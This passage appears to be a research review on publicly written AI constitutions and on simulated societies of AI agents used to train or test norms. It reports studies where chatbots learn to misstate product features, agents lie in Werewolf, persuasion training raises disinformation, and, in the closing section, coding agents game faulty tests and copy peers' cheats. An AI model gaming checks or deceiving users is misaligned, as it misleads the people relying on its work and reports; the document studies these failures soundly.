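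Their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, starts from specific situations. They asked 500 Americans, recruited to match the population by age, sex and politics, to choose one of three requests to a chatbot. The requests came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to in responding. If someone offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices from their own life and what had mattered to them. GPT-4 turned the answers into a "values card", which had a title, a summary and a list of things to look for. For the abortion question, one participant's criterion was whether the chatbot could help the girl find people with more life experience to talk to. A word like "honesty" can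 produce several cards, where one might be about admitting the limits of the evidence and another about noticing how one's words could be misunderstood.

Next, participants read short stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a person switches from relying on one value to relying on another. They said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values for that kind of situation. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants judged, for instance, that helping users put their own understanding into words was wiser than handing them a list of viewpoints.

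The researchers used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, to find the leading values. PageRank counts indirect support, so if people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the support for A also strengthens D. "Informed Autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion expressed most often, rose in this ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the process can find relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts beforehand, though the result covers only one value in one scenario.

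In the study, 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. The method also did better in surveys than two Polis votes the researchers ran for comparison. But participants judged only the graph, because the researchers hadn't yet trained a model on it. The girl's question may still divide people who approve of each other's values cards. The interview leaves out slogans and policies, which helps people understand each other but also removes much of what they disagree about.

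Another reason for caution is that the researchers had GPT-4 write stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so a persuasive story might win votes for a weak value. They acknowledge this and suggest replacing the stories with real accounts from users. They also accept that no wiser value will resolve conflicts about who wins and who loses. For these, they suggest separate models for different people, or an ordinary vote.

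### Judging particular cases

Another way to avoid vague wording is to have people decide what a model should do in specific cases and use their decisions as precedents, as courts do. Huang and colleagues recommend exploring this approach. Klingefjord and colleagues object that one such proposal, based on case law, requires someone to decide in advance who the experts are.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a public exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged possible answers to specific requests on which opinions were likely to differ. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 requests, ranked four answers to each and explained the ranking. Participants didn't have to read OpenAI's Model Spec. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and OpenAI compared its rankings with the participants'.

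Participants and a model applying OpenAI's Spec agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate agreement with the written rules, because the model had itself been trained on data about human preferences, which OpenAI says probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec.

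OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a language model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The automated method could handle far more responses, but it missed subtleties. For one conversation, only the researcher saw that participants would want the assistant to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent.

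OpenAI then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. It argues that people who judge one answer at a time can't see every consequence. A participant might reasonably approve a piece of erotica without thinking about children's safety, or a persuasive political message without considering what would happen if someone sent out a million of them. That is a fair reason not to adopt the rankings automatically. But OpenAI never showed participants the rules it had derived from their answers, so it doesn't know whether they would have agreed.

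### Who takes part and who decides

The participants in these studies are a small part of the public that AI systems affect. The Habermas Machine groups all lived in the UK, and most were recruited through a crowdsourcing site. The public constitution and the moral graph came from Americans. OpenAI's group was more international, but a third of its members lived in the United States and all of them could read English. Tessler and colleagues see no reason why their findings should be specific to Britain, and they got similar results with their representative sample. Their argument is more convincing for the mediation procedure than for what people agreed on. Huang and colleagues expect that other communities would write different principles.

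People can also take part in these experiments without having power over the result. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-known scale of citizen participation that separates consulting people from giving them authority over the decision. By that standard, OpenAI's exercise was a consultation. Huang and colleagues did train a model on the public's choices, but they set the threshold, moderated the statements and wrote the final wording. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews ten projects that OpenAI funded to design ways for the public to shape AI. It finds that the projects shared several unspoken assumptions and encourages forms of participation that start outside the technology industry. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) argues that a few private firms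 are still writing the rules by which AI will govern public life.

### Revising an agreement

A constitution that the public writes once becomes a fixed specification when training ends, and it can quickly become outdated. The Anthropic principles that Huang and colleagues used for comparison dated from 2023. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the company replaced them in January 2026 with a very different 79-page document.

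The Habermas Machine includes a revision step, in which group members criticise a draft and vote on a new one. The experiments stopped after one round of critiques, but Tessler and colleagues say the process could continue. New participants can also extend an existing moral graph by adding values and arrows, without starting again. Collective Constitutional AI would need a new vote and another round of training to change its rules. OpenAI's method looks for places to change an existing document, so the company could repeat it with each new version.

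Beltoft and colleagues propose making revision a duty. In November 2026 they set out a procedure for publicly developed national AI models, with Denmark as their example. A deliberative body would review the constitution on a schedule and give each provision one of three labels:

- **Settled.** People agree on the text after deliberation, or it protects human rights.
- **Contested.** Informed people still disagree about values, and the disagreement follows social groups rather than individuals. The constitution prints the minority's version beside the main one, with equal standing.
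- **Underdetermined.** The constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for instance because the law differs between the countries where people use the model.

Including minority versions of provisions alongside the main version addresses two weaknesses of the earlier experiments. Drafters don't have to find wording vague enough for everyone to accept, and a minority can lose a vote without its position disappearing. If the same group's view appeared as the minority version in edition after edition, anyone could see that the process might be failing that group. For contested provisions, a model could present both positions, use the main version by default, or pass the decision to a person.

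Beltoft and colleagues tested the procedure only in a simulation. The constitution stayed stable when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the seats on the deliberative body went to people with good intentions. A real government would have to find a way to meet that condition.

Repeated revision also takes up people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Frequent revision would then take much less of people's time, but the agreement would be between AI agents, and people would still have to check that their representatives had represented their views accurately.

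## Simulated societies as a source of training data

Some researchers simulate discussions among AI agents that don't represent particular people. They have the agents answer difficult questions, react to each other's answers and revise their own, then train a model on the record. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), a survey, groups together three methods of this kind: Stable Alignment, MATRIX and SOTOPIA-π. All three used models that are now far behind the best, so their scores are out of date. But researchers still build on their central idea that a model can learn how to behave from simulated social interaction, much as people learn from real interaction.

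### A hundred agents on a grid

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* that people learn norms by acting, seeing how others respond and adjusting, whereas a language model trains in isolation on a fixed body of text. They built a simulated society called Sandbox, with one agent on each square of a 10-by-10 grid. Each agent is a language model with a memory of the questions it has answered and the feedback it has received. The 9,662 questions came from a dataset that Anthropic had collected for RLHF and concern contentious or dangerous subjects, such as how to steal money from a cash register without getting caught.

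Each question goes through four steps:

1. An agent looks up its answer to the most similar earlier question and drafts a new answer consistent with it.
2. It sends the draft to some of the other agents. Each of them rates the draft from 1 to 7 and gives a reason.
3. The agent revises the draft in light of the ratings and comments. It stores the revision in memory, where it constrains later answers.
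4. Observer agents, which have no memory, rate both the draft and the revision for alignment and for engagement, meaning how much they would like to continue the conversation.

The simulation stops when the product of the average alignment and engagement ratings no longer rises. Rating engagement presumably discourages agents from refusing every question, which would be safe but unhelpful.

Liu and colleagues ran three societies of this kind, one each with OpenAI's text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. ChatGPT played the observers. The record of drafts, ratings, comments and revisions yielded 169,000 training samples.

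### Three stages of training

The model that learned from these samples was Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. It took no part in the simulation. Liu and colleagues call their training method Stable Alignment, and it has three stages:

- **Imitation.** The model sees several answers to the same question and learns to prefer the one with the highest rating.
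- **Self-criticism.** The model sees a question with an answer and learns to write the kind of feedback that the agents gave.
- **Realignment.** The model sees a question with a bad answer attached, and learns to write feedback on that answer followed by a better one.

Self-criticism uses ordinary imitation of the recorded feedback. The other two stages use a contrastive loss, which teaches the model to favour the best answer and to move away from the others:

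$$J = J_{\text{best}} + \lambda \sum_{i \neq \text{best}} \max\left\{ J_{\text{best}} - J_i + (r_{\text{best}} - r_i)\,M,\; 0 \right\}$$

*J*_best and *Jᵢ* measure how unlikely the best answer and answer *i* are under the model, so training is meant to make *J*_best small. The answers' ratings are *r*_best and *rᵢ*. The constant *M* converts the difference in ratings into the required gap between *J*_best and *Jᵢ*, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty for falling short of that gap.

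Suppose the agents rated a refusal to help with the cash register 6 and a list of tips for the theft 2. With *M* at 0.5, the model should be less likely to produce the tips than the refusal, with a loss at least (6 − 2) × 0.5 = 2 higher. If its losses are 1.2 on the refusal and 1.5 on the tips, the gap is only 0.3, which is 1.7 too small. With *λ* at 0.2, the value that Liu and colleagues recommend, the total loss is 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.7 = 1.54. If the tips had been rated 5, the required gap would be 0.5 and the penalty 0.04. For the same losses, a lower rating for the worse answer therefore leads to a larger penalty. Once the gap is wide enough, the penalty disappears and the model trains only on the best answer. Liu and colleagues found that too large a *λ*, or too many bad answers per question, led to lower alignment ratings and less fluent text.

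### What the scores compare

Human raters scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 on 200 questions that the simulation had not used. An adversarial version of the test added a bad answer to the end of each question to try to get the model to continue with similarly bad content.

| Training | Standard test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, without Sandbox data | 5.49 | 2.52 |
| Copying the good answers only | 6.31 | 3.49 |
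| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 6.54 | 5.83 |
| Stable Alignment, imitation only | 6.43 | 6.27 |
| Stable Alignment, without realignment | 6.56 | 6.59 |
| Stable Alignment, all three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 |

A small model thus came close to the ChatGPT of the time. In a separate survey, 206 people found its answers about as harmless as ChatGPT's and more engaging.

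Liu and colleagues trained both the Stable Alignment model and the DPO model on data from Sandbox, so Stable Alignment's lead over DPO shows that it made better use of the simulated discussions. The comparison does not test whether those discussions were better than other data. Most of the improvement came from realignment, and the contrastive loss does not explain the lead on the standard test, since the imitation stage alone scored slightly below DPO.

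Some of the jump from 6.59 to 8.23 on the adversarial test may come from familiarity with that kind of attack. In the realignment stage, the model practised on questions with a bad answer attached, which is the form the adversarial test takes. Familiarity can't explain all of the gain, because realignment also raised the score on the standard test, where the questions had no bad answer attached.

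### One model plays every role

Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, object that Stable Alignment takes its guidance from models that are already aligned. Their system, MATRIX, uses a single model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The model plays everyone its answer might affect, as in a monopolylogue, a play in which one actor performs every part.

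Given the question about the cash register, the model would first write an answer, quite possibly a list of tips. It would then invent a scene with a cashier, a shop manager and a thief who follows the tips. The scene would also include objects whose state can change, such as the register. The thief would act, and the others would react according to their own interests. The same model also serves as a "social modulator", which rejects impossible actions, decides which characters would notice an event and records any harm. Finally, the modulator would summarise what happened, perhaps that the cashier lost her job, and the model would use the summary to criticise and rewrite its answer.

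A scene has up to four roles and twelve interactions, which makes it slow to run for every request. Pang and colleagues therefore trained the model on the rewritten answers and scene transcripts to give the better answer directly.

In the human evaluation, 35 volunteers compared answers to harmful requests. Their 875 ratings favoured a MATRIX-trained model with 13 billion parameters over GPT-4. This is a narrow test of values because the requests all came from a collection designed to provoke harmful answers, so a model could do well by being cautious. The training didn't make the model less useful elsewhere, since the 30-billion-parameter version scored 6.99 on a test of general conversation both before and after.

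*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated consequences at a different point, before anyone rates the answer. In its shopping example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer has it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings has learned to claim that two of them do, and the customer is satisfied until the television arrives. In the paper's alternative training method, a simulated customer chooses a product and finds out whether it meets the requirement before rating the answer.

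Liang and colleagues measured the real benefit to the customer. They scored a purchase that fails the requirement as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as the lowest price available for a suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying 1,000 dollars when 800 would have been enough therefore scores 0.8. Training with immediate ratings raised satisfaction, but the real benefit fell below zero. Training with simulated hindsight raised both, and a study with human participants also found gains in both. The method works because the chatbot can influence customers' expectations but not the outcomes they later see in the simulation. These experiments used a table of every product's true features, and no such table exists for checking a chatbot's answer to a question like whether to leave a job.

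### Learning from role-played encounters

SOTOPIA is an environment in which two language models play characters with private goals. In one encounter, Sam wants to persuade Mia to join a trip she has already declined. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) turned such encounters into training data in *SOTOPIA-π*. GPT-4 invented 100 new situations, different pairs of characters played each one ten times, and GPT-4 scored each character from 0 to 10 on how far it had achieved its goal. The researchers then trained Mistral-7B to imitate the conversations with high scores.

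The researchers compared two sources of conversations. In behaviour cloning, GPT-4 plays both characters and Mistral copies it. In self-reinforcement, Mistral plays both characters and learns from its own best performances. Across all 90 test situations, GPT-4 rated the results as follows:

| Model | Goal achievement |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 5.07 |
| Self-reinforcement | 5.83 |
| Behaviour cloning | 7.27 |
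| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 7.62 |
| GPT-4 | 7.62 |

Human judges rated the best trained model lower than GPT-4 did. On the 14 hardest situations, GPT-4 gave the model 5.71 and itself 5.89, nearly a tie, while people gave them 4.29 and 5.25. The model had learned partly to behave well and partly to behave in ways that GPT-4 rates highly, which is a familiar result of training on a judge's scores.

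Achieving a goal is also different from having good values. Wang and colleagues tested models in a situation where a character wants to injure someone. The untrained model went ahead with the plan in every conversation. The models trained by cloning alone or self-reinforcement alone did the same, and used more toxic words than the untrained model. The model trained with both methods went ahead in 44% of conversations, the same as GPT-4. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that social training can make a model safer, but the result comes from only nine conversations per model in one situation.

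Later work has mostly refined the reward. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) rewards individual remarks instead of whole conversations. A language model reads the finished conversation and estimates how much each remark contributed, and the system multiplies that share by the final score. If Sam scores 9 and his offer to show Mia some photographs gets a share of 0.8, the offer earns 7.2, while small talk with a share of 0.1 earns 0.9. The method adds similar scores for other qualities, such as building the relationship. It beat SOTOPIA-π in all four kinds of situation tested, from persuasion to collaboration. Yu and colleagues note, however, that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better deal, and the part of the reward that measures progress towards the goal would credit it.

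*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) again has one model play everyone, and trains it by reinforcement learning as the conversation unfolds. On SOTOPIA, the model learned to look for compromises, such as fried chicken tonight in return for a salad bar tomorrow. In Werewolf, a party game in which hidden werewolves try to avoid being voted out, it learned to lie about its identity and turn votes against innocent players. The werewolves' share of wins rose from about 55% to 72%. The same kind of practice led to compromise in one setting and deception in the other because that was the behaviour each setting rewarded.

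Jiang and colleagues conclude that social intelligence can emerge without human supervision, but their training needed a lot of outside help. The model first learned by imitating good examples, including games played by human experts, and GPT-5 filtered out remarks that were unnatural, repetitive or in a mixture of languages. Without such safeguards, the model earned rewards through meaningless conversation, and training failed.

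### Social interaction or copying

Training a model on a stronger model's output is called distillation, and it works without a simulated society. The agents in Sandbox were larger than the model that learned from them, and some had already learned from human preferences through RLHF. Perhaps Alpaca improved because it copied GPT-4, and the grid, the neighbours and the comments made no difference. Liu and colleagues partly invite this reading by presenting their work as evidence that larger models can supervise smaller ones.

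Several of their own experiments bear on the question. In the most direct one, they generated the training data with a single agent that had no neighbours and so no chance to improve its answers. They tested the model trained on this data on the standard questions and on prompts designed to draw out toxic text, where a higher score is better.

| Base model and test | No Sandbox data | One agent | Full society | Share of the gain that one agent achieved |
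|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, standard | 5.49 | 7.22 | 7.35 | 93% |
| LLaMA, toxic prompts | 10.6 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 29% |
| LLaMA-2, standard | 5.73 | 7.26 | 7.42 | 91% |
| LLaMA-2, toxic prompts | 10.9 | 12.2 | 14.2 | 39% |

On ordinary questions, copying one agent was nearly as good as learning from a hundred. The society made much more difference to how well the model withstood provocation, but this may be due to the revised answers rather than interaction between agents. A comparison with a single agent that criticised and rewrote its own drafts would have separated the two effects.

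In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used only agents that had not been trained with a reward model, such as text-davinci-002. The scores hardly changed, at 7.31 on the standard test and 8.22 on the adversarial one. This is good evidence that the agents did not need RLHF training. But text-davinci-002 had 175 billion parameters and Alpaca had only 7 billion, so the smaller model could still have been imitating a stronger one. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT, which was trained on human preferences, still supplied the observers' ratings.

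Liu and colleagues also report that the model learned more slowly and less well when the agents had no memory, a condition they equate with plain distillation. This is evidence that accumulated experience helps. But the benefit was smaller for a stronger model. Stable Alignment raised the smaller of two Google models from 6.21 to 7.49 on the standard test, and the larger from 7.33 to 7.55. Distillation would produce this pattern, because a strong student has less to gain from copying, but so would a test on which scores above 7.5 are hard to reach.

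SOTOPIA-π separates the two explanations more cleanly and finds a larger gain from copying than from practice. Cloning GPT-4 raised Mistral's score by 2.20 points, while self-reinforcement, in which Mistral practised with itself, raised it by 0.76. Self-reinforcement after cloning added another 0.35. Practice does help, but GPT-4 chose which performances to learn from, so even this gain depends partly on a stronger model's judgement.

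MATRIX offers the best evidence that simulation itself helps, because no stronger model helps produce the data. Pang and colleagues compared it with a method in which the same model criticises its answers using general written principles, as in Constitutional AI. Answers written after a simulated scene won between 80% and 94% of the comparisons on four sets of questions, with GPT-4 as judge. Adding roles and interactions also made answers more harmless. Including transcripts of the scenes in the training data raised the trained model's win rate against the original model from 85.2% to 93.3%.

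A scene with a dozen interactions uses far more computation than a single round of criticism, which may account for part of the difference. Pang and colleagues also offer a proof that MATRIX does at least as well as the written principles. The proof assumes that a larger set of simulated criticisms is at least as useful as any one of them, and it applies only if criticism from the principles is weak enough. They say that the simulation activates knowledge of social norms from the model's original training and creates no new knowledge. A model trained on thousands of stories about theft can work out what happens to the cashier, but may not do so unless prompted.

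Members of the same team later used a larger simulated society to produce training data for general use. Tang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Post-Training Data for LLMs through Multi-Agent Simulation*, created 1,000 agents from the anonymised profiles of real users of the social network X, and let those with similar profiles interact in small groups. This interaction made the requests in the data more varied, and the data was better than data from agents that communicated at random or not at all. A model trained on 20,000 examples did slightly better than Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two tests of general helpfulness, although Meta had used more than 10 million. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct had played the agents and written the examples, so the new model learned how to answer requests from a model that was already aligned, and inherited much of what Meta's 10 million examples had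 taught.

The comparisons suggest that simulated interaction is useful for getting more out of existing models, mainly by producing specific criticism and revised answers. None shows agents arriving at a norm that was not already in the models or their instructions.

### Whose norms a simulated society teaches

The researchers instructed the agents in Sandbox to rate how well an answer fitted "shared social values", which they listed as being harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful. The agents therefore had little to settle among themselves, which makes Sandbox closer to a hundred agents enforcing a fixed specification than to a community that works out its own norms.

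With different instructions, models would have learned different behavior. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over a simulated audience of 20 characters, who chose between competing sales pitches, election messages or social media posts. After training, Qwen3-8B's social media posts beat those of its original version about 57.5% of the time. The share of its posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, despite instructions to stay truthful. Disinformation fell in the posts of the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, but across the two models and five measures of harm, harm increased in nine of the ten combinations.

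Real people partly shared the simulated audience's preferences, choosing the trained Llama model's sales pitches over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. Training with a simulated audience can therefore make a model more persuasive to real people. Whether it also makes the model honest depends on what the designers reward.

Liu and colleagues admit two further limits. Their method assumes that norms don't change, whereas real societies revise theirs, and agents built from publicly available models may mostly reflect mainstream judgements. The design of Sandbox probably adds to both problems. An agent's memory ties each new answer to its earlier ones. All hundred agents in a society also run on the same model, and the instructions distinguish them only by a number and their past answers, so no agent represents a minority with its own view of an issue.

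Liu and colleagues suggest giving agents access to search engines, so that they can learn of changes, and using models trained on the writing of underrepresented communities. Even if the agents learned that a norm had changed, the model trained on their discussions would not reflect the change until someone ran the simulation and the training again. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) describes a platform that repeats this cycle of simulation and training. After each round of simulation, one component scores the agents' output, another explains the faults, a third rewrites weak answers and a fourth trains the underlying model on the result. Over four rounds, two very small models improved by 3.0% to 3.7%, as judged by a language model.

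Agents can also learn from people before they enter a simulation. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play the user of an AI assistant, using real conversations and people's own accounts of why they had sent each message. The model learned 13 awkward habits found in those conversations, such as changing the requirements halfway through or not answering a clarifying question. Ordinary assistant models are too cooperative in this role. On one benchmark, an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real users, but in 82% to 84% when leading models played the users.

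Agents that practised with MIMESIS as the user outperformed agents that practised with GPT-5.5 in tests with each of nine unfamiliar simulators. Such a simulator draws on people for information that a society of assistant models lacks. However, it reproduces how people behave towards an assistant, and the agent is still rewarded for succeeding at the task. The platform for repeated simulation leaves more room for human judgement, because a person can take over the scoring, explaining or rewriting in any round.

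## Simulated societies as a test of norms

Researchers can also use a simulated society to try out a norm without training a model on the result. They give a group of AI agents a rule, let the agents interact repeatedly, and measure how well the agents follow the rule and how it affects the group. They can then rerun the same society under a different rule, which nobody can do with a real community.

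### How to build a test

Such a test needs agents that remember earlier encounters, a norm, some way to sanction violations, and measures of compliance and welfare. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) uses a public goods game, a standard exercise in experimental economics, in which six copies of a language model play for 40 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 10 tokens and chooses how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among all the agents, whether or not they contributed. An agent can also pay one token to take three away from another.

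Suppose a researcher uses this game to compare two norms. Norm A tells agents to contribute all 10 tokens. Norm B adds that they must pay one token to punish anyone who doesn't. A round can then go in several ways:

| What happens | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | 15 | – | 90 |
| One agent keeps its tokens, nobody punishes | 12.5 | 22.5 | 85 |
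| One agent keeps its tokens, the other five punish | 11.5 | 7.5 | 65 |
| Everyone keeps their tokens | – | 10 | 60 |

Under norm A, an agent who breaks the rule earns 22.5 tokens instead of 15. Under norm B it earns only 7.5, so a selfish agent does better by contributing. But punishment reduces the group's total earnings in each round it is used. Suppose one agent free-rides throughout under norm A, but stops after a single punished round under norm B. Over ten rounds, the group earns 850 tokens under norm A and 65 + 9 × 90 = 875 under norm B. Over four rounds, it earns 340 under norm A and 335 under norm B. The norm with higher compliance can therefore produce lower welfare. These calculations assume that the free rider would stop and that the others would pay to punish, and the researcher runs the simulation to test both assumptions.

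Niranjani and colleagues compared two sources of rules. In one condition, the agents proposed rules and voted on them every ten rounds. In the other, a search program had tested many sets of rules in advance and kept the best, which resembled norm B. On a combined score with a maximum of about 0.6, the searched rules reached 0.47 and the voted rules 0.38. The researchers then lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so that if everyone in a group contributed, each ended up with 7.5 tokens instead of 10. The searched rules were fixed and still forced agents to contribute. They scored 0.48, compared with 0.51 for no rules and 0.54 for the voted rules. The agents who voted could see the new multiplier and adjusted.

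The measure of welfare matters as much as the game. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, had six agents gather materials for two building projects, and scored each society as

$$S = \max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C)$$

where *P* is the share of the work completed, *V* is the share of agents that survive and *C* is the frequency of aggressive acts. Every ten turns, an overseer removes the agent that has contributed least, so at most a third can survive.

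Agents whose rules told them to be helpful, harmless and honest completed 30% of the work and scored 0.249. Agents with seven specific rules, again found by automated search, completed 91% and scored 0.556. The first group used 62% of its actions to communicate, and the second less than 1%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that specific rules work better than vague principles. However, the search selected the seven rules by their scores in this game, while nobody had tuned the three principles to it. One of the seven, "Deposit resources immediately", is also useless outside the game, and honesty does not count toward the score.

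### How conventions arise and change

Other experiments start without a norm, to see whether the agents develop one. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly drew two agents at random from a population of 24 and had each pick one of ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent saw only its own last five encounters, and its instructions didn't mention a wider population. With three of the four models tested, the population still settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds, and the fourth took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

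Some letters became the shared convention much more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference at the start. A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how. Llama 3.1 agents with no history picked M 50.8% of the time, which is no different from chance, so a test of single agents with no history would have found no bias. The bias appeared after two failed encounters. Agents that had played M against Q and then Q against M picked M next 84.8% of the time, while agents with the mirror-image history picked Q only 45.1% of the time. By the third encounter, M led overall with 56.3%, and the lead grew because agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just succeeded.

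Once a population had settled on one letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other. With enough of them, everyone else switched. In experiments with people, this threshold was about a quarter of the group. Among the models it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the newcomers had to overturn. A small group could therefore improve some conventions or corrupt them.

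These agents developed a convention, but because it made no difference whether a group said Q or M, they had no reason to disapprove of anyone who broke it. Some evidence suggests that groups of agents also shift on matters of opinion. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly the majority view influenced agents in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, the majority's influence was as strong or stronger, while the model's own leaning tended to matter less. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction can amplify a model's bias, override it or create a new one, and that these effects don't grow in proportion to group size. A norm that holds in a group of ten agents may therefore not hold in a group of a thousand.

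*Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents could adapt as norms change. Its system, EvolutionaryAgent, gives each agent a personality, a career and a set of values. The simulation runs from 2000 to 2050 and introduces a new norm every decade, such as one that prioritizes environmental sustainability, followed by one that requires a fair distribution of the benefits of technology. Every two simulated years, another language model reads each agent's actions and questionnaire answers, then scores how well the agent fits the current norm. High-scoring agents survive and produce offspring, which inherit a mixture of their parents' traits with some random changes and replace the lowest-scoring agents.

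Li and colleagues compared this evolving population with two earlier kinds of agent that learn from feedback during their own lifetimes. Those agents performed worse whenever the norm changed, because they retained what they had learned under the old one. The population's performance held steady or improved, because some of its members usually suited the new norm already.

In the main experiments, however, the researchers wrote the sequence of norms in advance, so the agents adapted to changes they played no part in making. A population can also raise its score without any member adapting, because those that don't fit the norms disappear. This is a convenient way to choose among AI agents but a poor model of how people adapt. Selection for conformity also works equally well when the norm is cruel. Li and colleagues accept that unethical norms could develop in such a society, and want regulators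 to monitor it and intervene.

### Who enforces the rule

Under Norm B in the public goods game, a contributor who pays to punish a free rider ends the round with 11.5 tokens, while one who leaves the punishing to others ends with 12.5. If everyone leaves it to others, the norm collapses. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a remedy called a metanorm, under which agents also punish those who fail to punish. But *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* points out that agents are tempted to leave this punishment to others too. As a population evolves, the willingness to punish non-punishers also fades, unless the designer prevents this, as Axelrod did by tying that willingness to the willingness to punish the original offence.

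In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024), seven GPT-4 agents play a version of Axelrod's game. Each agent either takes a test honestly or cheats for about 30 extra points. Everyone then learns who cheated, and in the discussion that follows, an agent can give up 20 points to take 90 away from another. Each agent's instructions specify its boldness and vengefulness.

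Enforcement stabilizes bad norms as well as good ones. Ten runs with bold and vengeful agents ended very differently. In one, everyone punished everyone else, and in two, nobody punished at all. In two runs where almost every agent cheated, agents who punished cheating were themselves punished, because the others judged that they were disrupting order. Horiguchi and colleagues describe this as a type of metanorm. If it is, it is the reverse of Axelrod's, since it protected the cheats.

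The vengefulness in this experiment came from the researchers. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) makes a similar point about the whole field. Experimenters tell the agents what they stand to gain or lose, and a model that reads "You are participating in a public goods game" has probably seen such games in its training data. The experiments show that language models can sustain norms, but they don't show what matters to the models when nobody assigns them a stake.

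Agents can enforce norms without fines. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) models an economy in which AI agents refuse to trade with those that violate their norms. In this model, agents maintain alignment better if they adjust this exclusion to the current state of the population. The sanction works only while production is spread across many agents, because agents that depend on a sole supplier cannot boycott it.

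### Failures that appear only in groups

A model that follows a rule when it works alone may break it when it works among other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer that the test expected. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents and six commercial models, but about four fifths of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

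Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' code. When the record contained a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

The label may have given agents permission to cheat, or the record may simply have shown them how to pass an otherwise impossible test. Vaid found support for both explanations. When agents also read in the record that auditors had later withdrawn their approval of the cheat, the share who copied it fell from 96% to 68%, so approval mattered. Permission was enough for some agents even without an example, since 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that code which passed the visible tests would count as accepted. But 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw,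 which suggests that many of them used the record to learn how to cheat.

Hadfield's "normative competence" carries the same risk. Vaid's agents inferred from the record what the group tolerated, but the approval came from a faulty test, so that inference led them to break an explicit rule.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with the shared record, because agents were not randomly assigned cheating neighbours after the first round. The spread also depended on the task, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

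Honest agents could limit the damage if they spoke up early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before acceptance.

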